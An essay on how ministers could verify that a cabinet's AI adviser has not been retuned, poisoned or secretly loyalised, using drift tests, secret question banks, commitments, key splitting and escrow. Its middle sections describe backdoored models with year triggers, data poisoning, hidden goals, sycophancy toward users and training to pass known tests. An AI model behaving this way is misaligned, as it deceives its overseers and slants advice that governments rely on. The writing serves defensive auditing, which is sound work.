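A plain instruction to avoid political commentary sounds like ordinary civil-service neutrality, but it may suppress facts that embarrass the leader. In *Secretly Loyal AIs*, Banerjee describes a subtler method: someone trains the model to recognise a hidden code, then puts the code into an innocent-looking prompt. Banerjee recommends giving a developer's safety testers access to the system prompt and its change history. They would not spot a well-hidden code by reading, though, so the verifier also has to test how the adviser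 behaves.

To compare the old and new versions of the adviser, the verifier asks both the same questions from a bank it keeps. Each question could describe a proposal the leader has publicly backed and some evidence against it. If the adviser recommends the proposal anyway, the answer counts as leader-pleasing.

### How many answers it takes

Suppose that 10% of the old version's answers please the leader, and the verifier wants to notice if the new version's rate is 20%. With *n* independent answers from each version, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error in the difference) is

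√[(0.1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8) / *n*] = 0.5 / √*n*.

By convention, a test should raise a false alarm no more than 5% of the time when nothing has changed, and detect a change of the chosen size 80% of the time. Meeting both standards requires a real difference of about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the first plus 0.84 for the second). Setting 0.10 = 2.8 × 0.5 / √*n* gives √*n* = 14, so *n* is 196, and the verifier needs about 200 answers from each version.

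Smaller changes take many more answers to detect. Detecting a rise from 10% to 15% takes about 680 answers per version, and a rise from 10% to 12% takes about 3,800. A tamperer could therefore raise the rate from 10% to 20% in five small steps, each of which would probably escape a test with 200 answers. To catch this, the verifier should compare each new version with both its predecessor and a fixed baseline, such as the version that first went into service.

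*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) uses the same 2.8 rule and shows how easily such a test can go wrong. Kaplan asked each question in six wordings but treated the question as the independent unit, because a model tends to answer all six alike. If the correlation between wordings were 0.5, 200 answers would give only as much information as about 57 independent ones. Kaplan also sampled every model twice and compared the two samples. On one set of 180 prompts, they typically differed by about 3 percentage points, so a verifier who skipped this step might mistake such a gap for retuning. Another AI model scored the answers, and it gave the same label 98.5% of the time when it scored them again. Most of the noise came from the models under test, so more questions would help more than a better scorer.

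At a false-alarm rate of 5%, 150 harmless changes in a year would set off seven or eight alarms. If one further change was political, the test would have a four-in-five chance of catching it, so any given alarm would have only about a one-in-ten chance of having been caused by the political change. Repeating the test with new questions after each alarm would raise that to roughly 63% for a change that failed twice. The agency could also reduce false alarms by grouping its routine changes into one release a fortnight.

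An overall score can miss a change that affects only one subject. Suppose the bank has 20 questions on each of ten subjects, and retuning raises the leader-pleasing rate on ports from 10% to 60% and changes nothing else. The overall rate rises from 10% to 15%, and a test with 200 answers per version would detect that rise only about a third of the time. On ports alone, the typical result would be 2 leader-pleasing answers out of 20 before retuning and 12 out of 20 after, and chance would produce a gap that large only about 0.2% of the time. The verifier should therefore test each subject separately, but with a stricter threshold, because ten tests at the 5% level would give about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm.

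The adviser's settings can also affect how it behaves. Kaplan trained a small model on medical advice, three quarters of it subtly harmful. When the model reasoned step by step before answering, it seemed as well behaved as a copy trained only on correct advice. With the reasoning switched off, it gave the desired answer 30 percentage points less often on questions about whether it would seek more power or resources than its task needed. Operators often shorten the reasoning to save money, which could bring out a slant that earlier tests missed. The verifier should run the bank both with and without the reasoning.

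### Keeping the questions secret

An operator who learns the questions in the bank can train the adviser to answer them well while its answers to everything else change. The verifier would then certify a slanted adviser as unchanged. But if the bank is completely secret, outsiders can't tell whether the verifier chose questions to suit a conclusion.

As a compromise, the verifier can publish some questions and keep the rest secret. Anyone can use the published ones to follow the results over several years. Before each test, the verifier publishes a hash of the secret questions, with random characters added so that nobody can guess the text. It reveals some of these questions after the test. If the new version does much better on the public questions than on the secret ones, the operator may have trained it for the test.

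The log records every question the adviser receives, and the operator can usually read it, so a secret question can be used on the live system only once. If the verifier asked 50 secret questions for each of 150 changes a year, it would have to write 7,500 new questions annually. It's more practical to run most of the question bank on copies of both versions held outside the agency, and to ask the live system a few questions from ministers' accounts.

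None of this works unless the old version survives. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) compares two releases of Grok, which was possible only because Timoneda had saved conversations with the earlier one before xAI withdrew it.

### How much models change between versions

Public models' political behaviour changes from release to release, and outsiders usually can't tell why. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) scores successive models on how consistently they treat contrasting political prompts. OpenAI's score fell from 64.7% for GPT-5 to 43.0% for GPT-5.2, then rose to 57.2% for GPT-5.5. With swings this large, it is risky to infer from a changed score alone that someone gave a political order. A verifier with the log can also see what the operator changed just before the score did.

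The score also depends on the test. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 51.8% on that measure but 95% on its developer's own test of even-handedness, according to Anthropic's *Election safeguards update*. Both scores may be right, because the tests measure different things. Anthropic has acknowledged that there is no agreed definition of political bias or agreed way to measure it, according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025). Scorers also disagree. In Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers even-handed when one sounded helpful and neutral but did not address the request.

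A before-and-after comparison avoids part of this problem. The verifier only has to show that the adviser has shifted, not define perfect neutrality, and a scorer with a constant bias will apply it to both versions. Kaplan points out that the comparison fails if the scorer can't detect any of the change.

Averages can also hide differences in how an AI system treats different people. Timoneda held 7,500 scripted conversations with six AI systems, randomly assigning the user's politics. On abortion, Google's Gemma refused to take a position with anyone, while Claude took one with 35% of strongly conservative users and almost nobody else. Both looked centrist when Timoneda counted refusals as neutral. The two Grok releases also had similar averages, although the newer one had stopped accommodating liberals. The question bank for a cabinet's adviser should therefore include versions of each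 question written as if from the leader, a loyal minister and a sceptical one.

### Loyalties older than the record

A leader can also get slanted advice from an adviser whose configuration never changes. Supporters of the record reasonably reply that it closes the easiest routes to slanting advice and forces people who use the others to leave evidence for a later inquiry. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* similarly argues that people guarding against models that secretly serve someone's interests don't have to make tampering impossible, just difficult and risky enough to deter it.

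The reply is weakest when someone trained a loyalty into the model before the first hash. A before-and-after test would not reveal that loyalty any more than the hashes would, because both versions have it.

In a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, Banerjee and Aarne consider backdoors harder to find than a broad political slant. A backdoor is a behaviour that stays dormant until a particular trigger appears. In *Conflict of interest*, Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman describe an experiment in which models wrote normal code when told the year was 2023 but inserted security flaws when told it was 2024. A cabinet's adviser might similarly assess every port fairly except those that a certain company wants to build, and the test would miss this unless the question bank named the company.

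The hardest case, according to Banerjee and Aarne, is a capable model that works out for itself how to serve its secret principal in each new situation and hides what it is doing. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* reports that researchers can already train simpler secret loyalties into open-weight models, and that outsiders don't detect these loyalties by questioning the models.

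Auditors do better with more access. In another experiment that Dillingham and colleagues describe, researchers planted a hidden goal in a model and asked auditors to find it. Only auditors with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only question the model failed. Banerjee and Aarne likewise conclude that question-and-answer tests are not enough for national security, and that auditors should both inspect the weights and audit the training data.

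They argue that the data should be audited because a model gets its behaviour from it, and the finished weights may carry no obvious trace of what went in. They want developers to record each item's source and date, which model wrote any artificial examples, and every filter or alteration. They also want developers to plant known bad samples from time to time to check that the filters still catch them.

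Very little poisoned data is enough to plant a backdoor in a model. Banerjee and Aarne cite an Anthropic study in which 250 documents, about 287,000 tokens in all, did so in models with up to 13 billion parameters. If a filter removes 99.9% of the poisoned data, an attacker has to plant about 287 million tokens for 287,000 to get through. That is only 0.00029% of the 100 trillion tokens that a very large model might learn from. Some poisoned data also looks harmless to any reader. Banerjee and Aarne know of no way to detect three recently discovered kinds, and in tests of one of them, even an AI judge given an exact description of the attack failed to filter out the poisoned data.

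A government has a better chance of checking the data it adds itself. Kaplan's training sets had 6,000 examples each, so an official who spent a minute on each example could read a set in 100 hours. Reading it would expose crude flattery, but not the kinds of poison that look harmless. It is also better to make the record at the time than to reconstruct it later. *Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints* (2026) presents a method for inferring from a finished model which data trained it, but reports that the evidence weakens when the suspect data is a small part of a mixture.

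The verifier can also work from a short list of likely beneficiaries. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* estimates that about 25 people deserve high priority as possible principals of a secretly loyal model, or 500 to 2,000 if the list includes all the technical insiders. For one cabinet's adviser, the verifier might start with the leader, the leader's family, a few ministers and business owners, the supplier and the supplier's home government. The verifier would submit the same proposal under each name and check whether the recommendation changes. This test would still miss a backdoor with an unusual trigger.

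For loyalties trained into a model, defenders of tamper-evident records are right mainly about their value to a later inquiry. If someone has preserved the weights, and the log proves that this model advised the cabinet, investigators can examine it years later with better tools. Until then, hashes that keep matching may lead ministers to trust the adviser more than they should.

### False data and an honest model

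An aide who can't change the configuration can still feed the adviser false data. At a discount rate of 7%, the imaginary port's income is worth about $1.24 billion today, less than the $1.5 billion it costs, so the adviser should recommend against building it. If the sponsor inflates the traffic forecast by 25%, the income is worth about $1.55 billion and the port appears to make a small profit. The model, prompt and calculator have all worked correctly, so re-running the question on a trusted copy with the same forecast gives the same wrong answer.

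Signatures help a little, because the verifier will notice if anyone alters the statistics office's signed figures on the way to the adviser. But the office can just as easily sign a false figure, and the omission of an unwelcome report is even harder to detect.

The defenders' reply is stronger here. The log keeps the forecast, the date it was added and the account that added it, and in a few years people will know whether the ships came. An inquiry can then put the true figures into a preserved copy of the adviser and see what it would have recommended, so the sponsor could no longer blame the AI. The reply fails if the sponsor makes the false claim by telephone to the official who prepares the file, or if the data concerns something nobody can later measure.

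### Leading questions

A leader may slant the advice by how they ask for it, without changing any file. Language models tend to agree with the people they are talking to, which researchers call sycophancy. The user's influence on the adviser is the reverse of the hidden-lean trial, in which the agent swayed the analysts. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) distinguishes three ways a user can slant the advice: politically loaded terms, slanted premises, and information about the user's background.

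*How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) measured how a user's opinion changed 13 models' answers to 450 American policy dilemmas, as judged by a panel of three AI models. When the user stated no opinion, 18% of the answers treated one position as the only defensible one. That rose to 38% when the user argued for a side. The share that left out one side's facts or arguments rose from 9% to 28%.

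The gap between answers to right-leaning and left-leaning users varied widely between models. On a scale from −10 (left) to +10 (right), it was 10.3 points for Llama 3.3 and 1.1 for Qwen3-32B. Kimi K2.5's answers moved against the user's stated opinion. All 13 models shifted to some extent when told only what sort of person was asking, and Kimi was among those that shifted most. Those answers more often looked balanced, so a reader might not notice the shift. A cabinet's AI adviser will often have information identifying the leader as the person asking, even if the leader has expressed no view.

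Fu and colleagues measured single answers, in one country's political terms, but not whether anyone decided differently as a result. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) measured decisions in an experiment with 1,500 people and 30 tasks, such as investing money or sharing it with others. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the choice with an AI model before deciding. The model gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Even so, talking to it brought people who had leaned opposite ways closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. When the researchers told the model to be more sycophantic, this moderating effect shrank, but choices did not become more extreme than those of people who had not chatted with it. Most of the 249 experts the researchers surveyed had predicted that the AI would polarise choices.

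This is good news for a leader who sincerely wants advice, since even a flattering adviser may mention something the leader had overlooked. It's less reassuring if the leader wants a document to show the cabinet, because the leader can quote the supporting arguments and leave out the rest.

The record is useful here if it contains the leader's exact words. Anyone who read "Explain why the port is vital to the nation" would recognize a leading question. The verifier can ask a copy of the adviser the same thing neutrally, without the leader's name, and compare the two answers. The agency could do this routinely for major decisions and give ministers both answers. To avoid this, a leader might discuss the port with the adviser's operators beforehand or have an official ask the question, but either would involve another witness.

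### Choosing the agreeable model

Banerjee and Aarne suggest that governments buy AI models from several developers and have them check each other's work. An attacker who has corrupted one supplier's model probably hasn't corrupted the others, and a disagreement between them would prompt questions. But the same arrangement lets a leader ask one model after another until one gives the opinion the leader wants. If four models would each support a weak proposal 25% of the time, independently of each other, there is a 68% chance that at least one will support it.

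If all four models write to the same log, ministers can find the three refusals. The agency can also choose in advance which models will assess a type of decision, and attach every answer to the cabinet papers. But an aide can consult a commercial chatbot on a private phone and bring only the favourable answer to the meeting. The defenders' reply depends on ministers refusing to consider advice that has no receipt, which they may find awkward when the leader brings it.

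### Replacing the adviser

Finally, a leader can openly replace the adviser with a more agreeable one. The leader will usually have a respectable excuse, since suppliers retire old models and new ones are often better. The record will show a new model, a date and perhaps the leader's signature, but no tampering.

Ministers can still use the question bank to compare the proposed adviser with the old one. If the old adviser pleases the leader in 10% of its answers and the proposed one in 40%, about 30 answers from each should be enough to detect the difference. The agency should run this comparison before the switch and keep the old adviser available for some months afterwards, so that ministers can ask both the same questions.

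The leader may read the results and choose the new adviser because of them. The tamper-evident log would later give an inquiry proof of the choice, but the inquiry would not need it to discover a decision the leader had announced. The leader could also abolish the question bank and the log along with the old adviser. The witnesses would notice that the log heads had stopped arriving, but they could not know what the new adviser was telling the cabinet.

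## Keeping the contents secret but recoverable

Witnesses can confirm that a log is intact without reading it, but an inquiry may one day need to see what ministers asked the adviser and what it answered. A cabinet's questions are state secrets, and no government will publish them just to prove the log is intact. The operator therefore has to commit publicly to the contents without revealing them, and has to give up the power to decide alone whether anyone ever reads them. Cryptography hides the contents well, but recovering them later also depends on custodians, who may be frightened or careless, and on copies, which can be destroyed.

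### Commitments

Kroll and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, compare a commitment to a document in a sealed envelope, which outsiders can't read and nobody can change, except that anyone may copy the commitment and nobody has to guard it. To commit to a system prompt, the adviser's software first draws a random value of 256 bits. It then hashes the random value and the prompt together:

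commitment = SHA-256(random value, prompt).

The software publishes the commitment in the log, and the operator keeps the prompt and the random value private. To open the commitment later, the operator reveals both, and anyone can repeat the calculation. If an official has deleted the line about the traffic forecast from the prompt, the result will not match the published commitment.

The commitment needs a random value because many secrets are short or predictable enough to guess. Suppose a foreign intelligence service suspects that the cabinet has asked about one of 10,000 known projects, in one of 100 likely wordings. A laptop could hash all million candidates in about a second and see which one matches a plain hash in the log. With a random value in front, the service would have to try up to 2<sup>256</sup> values for each candidate. The software should draw a new value for every entry.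 Otherwise two identical questions would have identical commitments, and outsiders could see that the leader had asked again.

The length of an entry can also reveal something about its contents. In a clinical trial's audit trail, for example, an unusually long entry may reveal that it concerns a medical scan. Kao (2026) therefore proposes, in *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows*, making every entry the same size. Kao's basic construction hashes each field without a random value, so the operator of a cabinet's log would have to add one. Equal sizes don't hide the number of entries, and a burst of questions at three in the morning suggests a crisis. To hide such bursts, the operator could publish log heads only at fixed times and add dummy entries to reach the same total every day.

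### Committing to a rule before using it

Kroll and colleagues want people affected by an automated decision to know that the same rule applied to everyone and that nobody designed it to single them out. Publishing the rule is not always possible. If a tax office revealed which features of a return trigger an audit, tax evaders would avoid them. The office could instead publish a commitment to its rule before it sees any returns, somewhere with a reliable date, such as a newspaper. For each return, it would then commit to the data and the decision, and supply a zero-knowledge proof that the committed rule produces that decision from that data. If a taxpayer objected, a court could order the office to open the commitments.

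Their main example is the American visa lottery, which distributes 50,000 immigrant visas a year. Some applicants suspect that it favours people who have helped the US government, so winners may face reprisals at home. The lottery for fiscal year 2012 at first reported incorrect results because of programming errors and lax management. Repeating a draw could not dispel the doubts, because the software took its random numbers from the computer's operating system and would get different ones the next time.

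Kroll and colleagues propose that the State Department commit to its software well in advance, and to the applications before the draw. The department would combine a secret number, which it had also committed to beforehand, with numbers drawn at a public ceremony, so that neither it nor the people running the ceremony could choose the winners. A proof would then show that the committed software and applications produced the announced result, without naming any applicant. The department could still invent applicants and give their places to its friends. Preventing that requires additional methods, which researchers have developed for electronic voting.

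A cabinet could use commitments in the same way for ports. In January, before any sponsor has applied, it commits to the prompt, the discount rate and the wording of the question that its adviser will use for every port that year. Each assessment then refers to the January commitment. If an official adds a line to the prompt for one sponsor in June, the official has to make a new commitment, dated June, or the operator will be unable to prove that the January rule produced the answer. But the January rule may be bad. Kroll and colleagues stress that proving software matches its specification does not show that the specification is lawful or sensible. An adviser can follow its rule exactly and consistently favour the leader's home town.

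### Sealed surveillance orders

American courts face a problem closer to a cabinet's, because they have to keep individual orders secret while showing the public that the system obeys the law. In 2016 US law enforcement agencies sent Google 27,850 requests for data on 57,392 accounts. Judges often seal the orders behind such requests so that suspects don't learn of them. The seals are supposed to be temporary, but courts forget about them, and outsiders can't ask for orders they don't know exist. Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge, proposed that every sealed order have a public cover sheet.

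In *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (2018), Frankle, Park and colleagues replace the cover sheet with commitments on a public append-only ledger. The judge posts a commitment to the order and the date its seal expires. The law enforcement agency posts a commitment to its request for data, with a zero-knowledge proof that the request matches an order. The company checks the judge's signature, hands over the data, and posts a commitment and a proof that it supplied only what the order covered. When the seal expires, anyone can ask the judge to open the commitment. A Brooklyn prosecutor arrested in 2016 had forged judges' signatures for about a year to eavesdrop on a love interest. With such a ledger, no judge's commitment would have matched the forged orders.

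The system can also prove that two commitments have the same contents without opening either. The operator of a cabinet's AI adviser could use this to prove each morning that yesterday's secret configuration was still in force. Courts could also publish totals. Each judge splits a count of orders into 12 pieces that are meaningless on their own, one for each of 12 appeals courts, and those courts jointly compute the national sum without seeing any judge's figure. In a simulation with 1,000 judges, the appeals courts' share of the computation took less than 20 seconds. A parliament could use the same method to learn how often ministries had changed their advisers' instructions.

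In a low-crime area, a criminal who saw that the local judge had posted a new commitment might guess that it concerned them. Frankle and colleagues therefore suggest that judges could sign as an unnamed member of a group. More fundamentally, they acknowledge that no technology can ensure that the ledger matches events. If an agency and a company collude, they can post nothing, and the scheme then relies on a judge to ask for the ledger entries when the data turns up as evidence in a trial. A minister who refuses any advice that lacks a receipt would provide a similar check. The design also assumes that judges follow the procedure, and a ruler's cabinet may have no one as independent as a judge.

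The researchers built and timed the cryptographic parts but did not run the system in a court. In 2018, MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, reported that they were exploring a prototype with federal judges. Goldwasser and Park (2017), in *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws*, designed a related system for cases where the rules are secret as well as the records. Their system would suit a government unwilling to disclose even the policy its adviser is supposed to follow.

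### Splitting the key

A commitment does not force anyone to open it. The operator may have sealed nonsense, or may delete the text as soon as an inquiry begins. Kroll and colleagues point out that everyone can then see that the operator has misbehaved, but not whether it lied at the start or is hiding something now. They suggest that overseers assume the worst about the missing file, much as American courts may when a party deliberately destroys evidence. That is enough only if the overseer can punish the operator. For a cabinet's adviser, it is safer to put the record in escrow, which means depositing it with others who may open it only under set conditions.

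The operator encrypts each day's entries, including the random values, with a new key and stores the encrypted file in several places. A single custodian who held the key could read all the entries, or could lose the key and make them unrecoverable. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to split a key into shares so that, for example, any three of five custodians can rebuild it but any two learn nothing about it.

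The method uses school geometry. Two points fix a straight line, and three fix a parabola. Suppose the key is the number 42. The software picks a random parabola whose height at *x* = 0 is 42, such as

height = 42 + 5*x* + 3*x*²,

and gives the five custodians its heights at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which are 50, 64, 84, 110 and 142. Custodians 1, 2 and 3 recover the key by calculating 3 × 50 − 3 × 64 + 84 = 42. Other groups of three use different multipliers. Two custodians can't do it, because for every possible key there is a parabola through their two points. Real software uses far larger numbers and keeps only the remainders after dividing by a large prime, so that the size of a share gives no hint either.

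A dishonest operator could hand out useless shares, so the custodians should regularly practise recovering a harmless entry. The operator should also publish a commitment to each share, which would expose a custodian who later supplied a false one.

Suppose someone puts pressure on the custodians, and each independently gives way with a probability of 20%. The record opens early if at least three of the five do so:

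10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058, or 5.8%.

If each custodian also has an independent 20% chance of losing their share, there is again a 5.8% chance that at least three shares will be missing and nobody will be able to open the record. Other arrangements change the balance between secrecy and recoverability.

| Shares needed | Opened early | Lost for good |
|---|---|---|
| One custodian with the whole key | 20% | 20% |
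| 1 of 5 | 67% | 0.03% |
| 2 of 5 | 26% | 0.7% |
| 3 of 5 | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.7% | 26% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.03% | 67% |
| 5 of 9 | 2.0% | 2.0% |

The best threshold depends on who is likely to pressure the custodians. A foreign service wants to read the record, so a high threshold protects better against it. A leader can probably read the agency's own copy already and is more likely to want the escrowed one destroyed. A low threshold protects better against that, because the leader would have to destroy four of the five shares if any two can open the record, but only two if opening it takes four. More reliable custodians help more than extra ones. Halving both risks to 10% cuts the three-of-five figures to 0.9%, while going from five custodians to nine cuts them only to 2.0%. These figures assume that custodians fail independently, but a leader may be able to coerce all of them at once.

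### A date for opening

Custodians need to know when to combine their shares. As on the surveillance ledger, each entry could carry a public opening date, so that anyone could see when it is overdue for opening. Any decision to extend the seal would need its own entry. The custodians might also open the record at the request of an inquiry, or if no log head has arrived for a month. The last rule would discourage the operator from switching off the log, but it would give an intruder who wanted the secrets a reason to do so. It would be safer for the custodians to open only the configuration when log heads stop arriving, and to leave the leader's questions sealed.

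A time lock works without custodians. The operator publishes the key inside a puzzle that takes a long chain of calculations to solve, each depending on the one before, so adding more computers doesn't help. The delay is hard to predict because it depends on how fast computers become. In 1999 Ron Rivest of MIT set a puzzle meant to take about 35 years. The programmer Bernard Fabrot solved it in 2019 after roughly three and a half years of computing. Time locks therefore seem better suited to delays of days than decades.

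Someone who copies an encrypted file today could decrypt it later if codebreaking improves. For the most sensitive records, Frankle and colleagues recommend commitments that hide their contents perfectly, even from an opponent with unlimited computing power. However, such an opponent could then open the commitment to a false text, because no commitment can provide both perfect secrecy and perfect protection against substitution.

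Shamir's shares also hide the secret perfectly, and each share is as long as the secret. The operator could therefore split the text instead of a key, leaving no encrypted file to crack. At the 1.2 terabytes a year estimated earlier, each custodian would need about one ordinary hard drive a year. Couriers would have to carry the drives, since sending the shares over a network would usually mean encrypting them. Storing the drives in a sealed archive with no network connection would protect them from hackers, but not from fire or decay. The custodians would also have to copy them every few years.

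### Who keeps the weights

To reproduce an old answer, investigators need the model as well as the text. The supplier usually has the weights, but it should not hold the only copy because it may have slanted the model. Nor should the agency that runs the model hold the only copy. A national archive, an audit office or a court could keep a full encrypted copy in a guarded computer room, while the five custodians share the key. A second encrypted copy in another city would protect against fire. The trillion-parameter model from the earlier example would fit on one drive, so guarding it would cost far more than storing it.

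With that drive, a thief would have a model that may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. The supplier would lose part of its advantage over competitors, and this risk might make it refuse escrow altogether. The government's loss is harder to estimate. A foreign service could privately test thousands of draft proposals on the stolen copy, learn which wording gets a favorable response, and phrase its real offers accordingly. The operator couldn't fix the theft as it would a stolen password, by changing it, and would have to retrain or replace the model.

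The danger is greatest during a check, when the custodians have combined their parts of the key and the weights are unencrypted on one machine. That machine should be isolated, and the checkers should erase it afterwards. The supplier's risk almost disappears if the adviser runs on a model that anyone may download, because only the adapter, the prompt and the documents are secret. A cabinet that wants a checkable adviser has good reason to choose such a model, even if it is somewhat less capable.

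### The Annals of the Joseon Dynasty

For most of its rule from 1392 to 1910, Korea's Joseon dynasty kept sealed records of its kings that even the kings could not read. According to the National Library of Korea, these records, the Annals of the Joseon Dynasty, fill 888 books, and the law barred people from viewing them except for a very special reason.

*Veritable Records (Sillok) of the Chosŏn Dynasty* (Hur, 2020) explains that two historians accompanied the king on government business and wrote down what he said and did. They also kept private drafts at home for more sensitive material. When a king died, a temporary bureau collected the drafts and many other papers and compiled the annals of his reign. Officials who needed a precedent could consult the finished volumes, and did so 258 times, but only while a historian watched and noted which volumes were taken off the shelf.

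Some kings tested the rule. In 1404 King Taejong fell from a horse while hunting and told his attendants not to let the historians know. The annals record both the fall and the order. In 1438 King Sejong, Taejong's son, asked to read the annals of his father's reign but gave up when the ministers objected. Kings could also keep historians out of the room. Taejong did so three times between 1401 and 1412, according to Suematsu's *Introduction to the Ri Dynasty Annals*, and each time he later let them back in.

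The worst breach came in 1498, under King Yeonsangun. Officials compiling the annals of the previous reign found a passage in the historian Kim Il-son's draft that seemed to deny the legitimacy of King Sejo, Yeonsangun's great-grandfather, who had seized the throne in a coup. Yeonsangun had Kim and others in Kim's circle executed. The government then restricted what the official daily record could contain and banned private drafts, which historians resumed only after Yeonsangun lost the throne in 1506. The draft may have been partly a pretext for the executions, since Grishina and Chumachenko (2024) analyse the purges of these years as a tool the king used to stabilise the political situation. Either way, the rule against reading the annals did not protect a historian whose draft had reached the compilers.

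By the late 16th century the government kept four sets of the books, one in the capital, Seoul, and the others in the towns of Chungju, Seongju and Jeonju. During the Japanese invasions of 1592 to 1598, fire destroyed every set except the one from Jeonju, which local scholars had hurriedly moved to a Buddhist hermitage on Mount Naejang. After the war the government printed new copies from it and placed sets on an island and on three remote mountains. Monk-soldiers from nearby temples later guarded them, usually 20 to 50 at each site.

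Even these sites suffered losses. A Manchu invasion in 1636–37 and a fire in 1653 damaged the island set. Japan's colonial authorities gave another set to Tokyo Imperial University in 1912, and the 1923 earthquake destroyed all but the 74 volumes that readers had borrowed. A third set disappeared during the Korean War and later turned up in North Korea. Two sets remain in South Korea, in Seoul and Busan.

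This history is a good argument for keeping copies far apart and in different hands, since four copies in one palace would have burned together. It also gives some support to opening records only after a delay. Historians wrote candidly about a living king for readers who would see the result only after his death, and Hur quotes a saying that the king feared nothing but heaven and the historians' brushes.

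The annals have serious gaps, however, as a model for checking an AI adviser. The compilers chose, cut and rewrote their material, and officials then washed the ink from most of the drafts in a stream and recycled the paper. This protected the historians, because nobody could trace a passage to its writer, but it also prevented anyone from comparing the annals with the drafts. Political factions later produced revised annals for three reigns, and readers can detect the changes only because the government also kept the earlier versions. An AI adviser's log should preserve the originals, or at least commitments to them.

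The annals also came too late to help ministers correct a bad decision. They relied on officials who dared to refuse a king, which Yeonsangun's officials could not do safely.

### Guarded advice and unrecorded questions

People who know that someone is keeping a record may say less, or say it elsewhere. Joseon's historians became guarded too. In 1452, long before the purge, most of them refused to hand in their private drafts for Sejong's annals, according to Suematsu. Many passages in the drafts had been inked out or altered, and some drafts were just copies of the royal secretariat's journal. Around 1470 the government began to require signed drafts for the annals of Sejo's reign, which Suematsu interprets as an attempt to suppress the truth about the coup. It dropped the requirement in 1545. An AI adviser's log that names the person behind every change could make honest officials guarded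 too.

More recent evidence comes from the US Federal Reserve. In 1993 members of its interest-rate committee learned that the Fed had kept transcripts of their meetings, which it then agreed to publish with a five-year delay. The economists Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat compared the committee's discussions before and after this change. They found that members prepared more carefully afterwards but also conformed more, and judged the better preparation to be the larger effect. The balance could be different in an autocracy, where an official may risk prison rather than the embarrassment a central banker risks in a democracy.

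The AI adviser's operators, unlike the adviser itself, have careers to protect, and they might instruct it to hedge every answer so that no recommendation could embarrass them later. The log would at least contain that instruction. A leader could also stop asking frank questions, or ask a trusted friend or a chatbot on a private phone instead.

Sealing parts of the record separately would reduce this problem. Most evidence of retuning is in the configuration, so verifiers could see changes to the prompt and filters within days, while the leader's questions stayed sealed for 20 years. Officials' names could stay sealed too, unless an inquiry found that a change was improper. The leader would have less to fear from using the adviser, and an aide who altered it could still expect quick discovery. But leading questions, the easiest way for a leader to slant the advice, would stay hidden longest.

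The government can also make the recorded adviser more useful than the alternatives, for example by giving only that adviser access to confidential forecasts. A leader determined to avoid the record could still do so, but an inquiry that opened the real entries would see how often the leader had used the adviser. If the questions dropped from 40 a month to three just as the cabinet was deciding on the port, the inquiry would have reason to ask where the leader had gone for advice instead.

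## Who could check the records in an autocracy

A verifier in an autocracy needs four things: a copy of the record that the ruler cannot alter, the skill to compare it with the running system, enough safety to report a mismatch, and an audience that can act on the report. All four were present in the Symantec affair. Anyone could download the certificate logs, Andrew Ayer knew how to search them, he could publish the results without fear of arrest, and the browser makers could stop accepting Symantec's certificates. Most people who might check a ruler's AI adviser lack at least one of the four. A minister, for example, may never have seen the log of the port decision, may be unable to read it, or may face prison for mentioning it.

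### Eight possible verifiers

| Candidate | A copy the ruler can't alter | Skill | Safety | An audience that can act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The leader | Yes, against aides | Hired | Yes | Yes: the leader can dismiss the aide |
| Rivals within the elite | Yes, if they receive log heads | Hired | While the leader needs them | Other members of the elite |
| A party inspection body | Only until the leader asks for it | Yes | Against anyone but the leader | The leader |
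| The operating engineers | Only if they smuggle one out | Yes | Very little | Their own superiors |
| The supplier | Yes, if it keeps one abroad | Yes | For staff abroad | Its home government, perhaps |
| A custodian abroad | Yes | Yes | Yes | Few people inside the country |
| Journalists and exiles | Of anything public or leaked | Some | Abroad, but not for sources at home | Readers, who can seldom act |
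| The public | Of anything public | A few people | In large crowds, at most | The public itself, through protest |

A rival within the elite, such as a security chief, could easily keep years of log heads on a phone. But a rival who finds a mismatch may gain more by using it to bargain privately with the leader than by telling the cabinet.

China's ruling party has an inspection body, the Central Commission for Discipline Inspection, whose investigation of Zhou Yongkang, a retired member of the party's top committee, led to a life sentence in 2015. The commission could catch an aide who slanted the AI adviser's advice. But it works under the party's Central Committee, which Xi Jinping leads as general secretary, and it has never publicly opened a case against a sitting general secretary.

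Engineers are usually the first to know about a change. In 2019 the Moscow mayor's office promised online voters a way to check their own votes, then dropped it. According to *Shut up and trust them* (2019) by Meduza, an independent Russian news site based in Latvia, programmers unofficially told members of the city's working group that their employer had ordered this. An engineer who said so publicly would risk dismissal or worse, but officials can easily deny a private remark.

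A supplier could keep its own log of every update, but it also wants the next contract. The ruler can pressure a domestic supplier's managers directly. The ruler can also replace a foreign supplier, or insist on running the model in the government's own data centre, where the supplier sees nothing.

A custodian abroad is safer. Estonia, a democracy, already keeps backups of important state databases in a Luxembourg data centre with legal protection much like an embassy's, so the arrangement is practical. In an autocracy, the difficulty would be persuading people at home to believe the custodian. Russian Election Monitor's *Remote electronic voting* (2021) reports that during Russia's 2021 parliamentary election, the head of the national election commission said attacks from the United States, Germany, Ukraine and other countries had hit the online voting systems. A ruler could dismiss a foreign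 custodian's evidence as another such attack.

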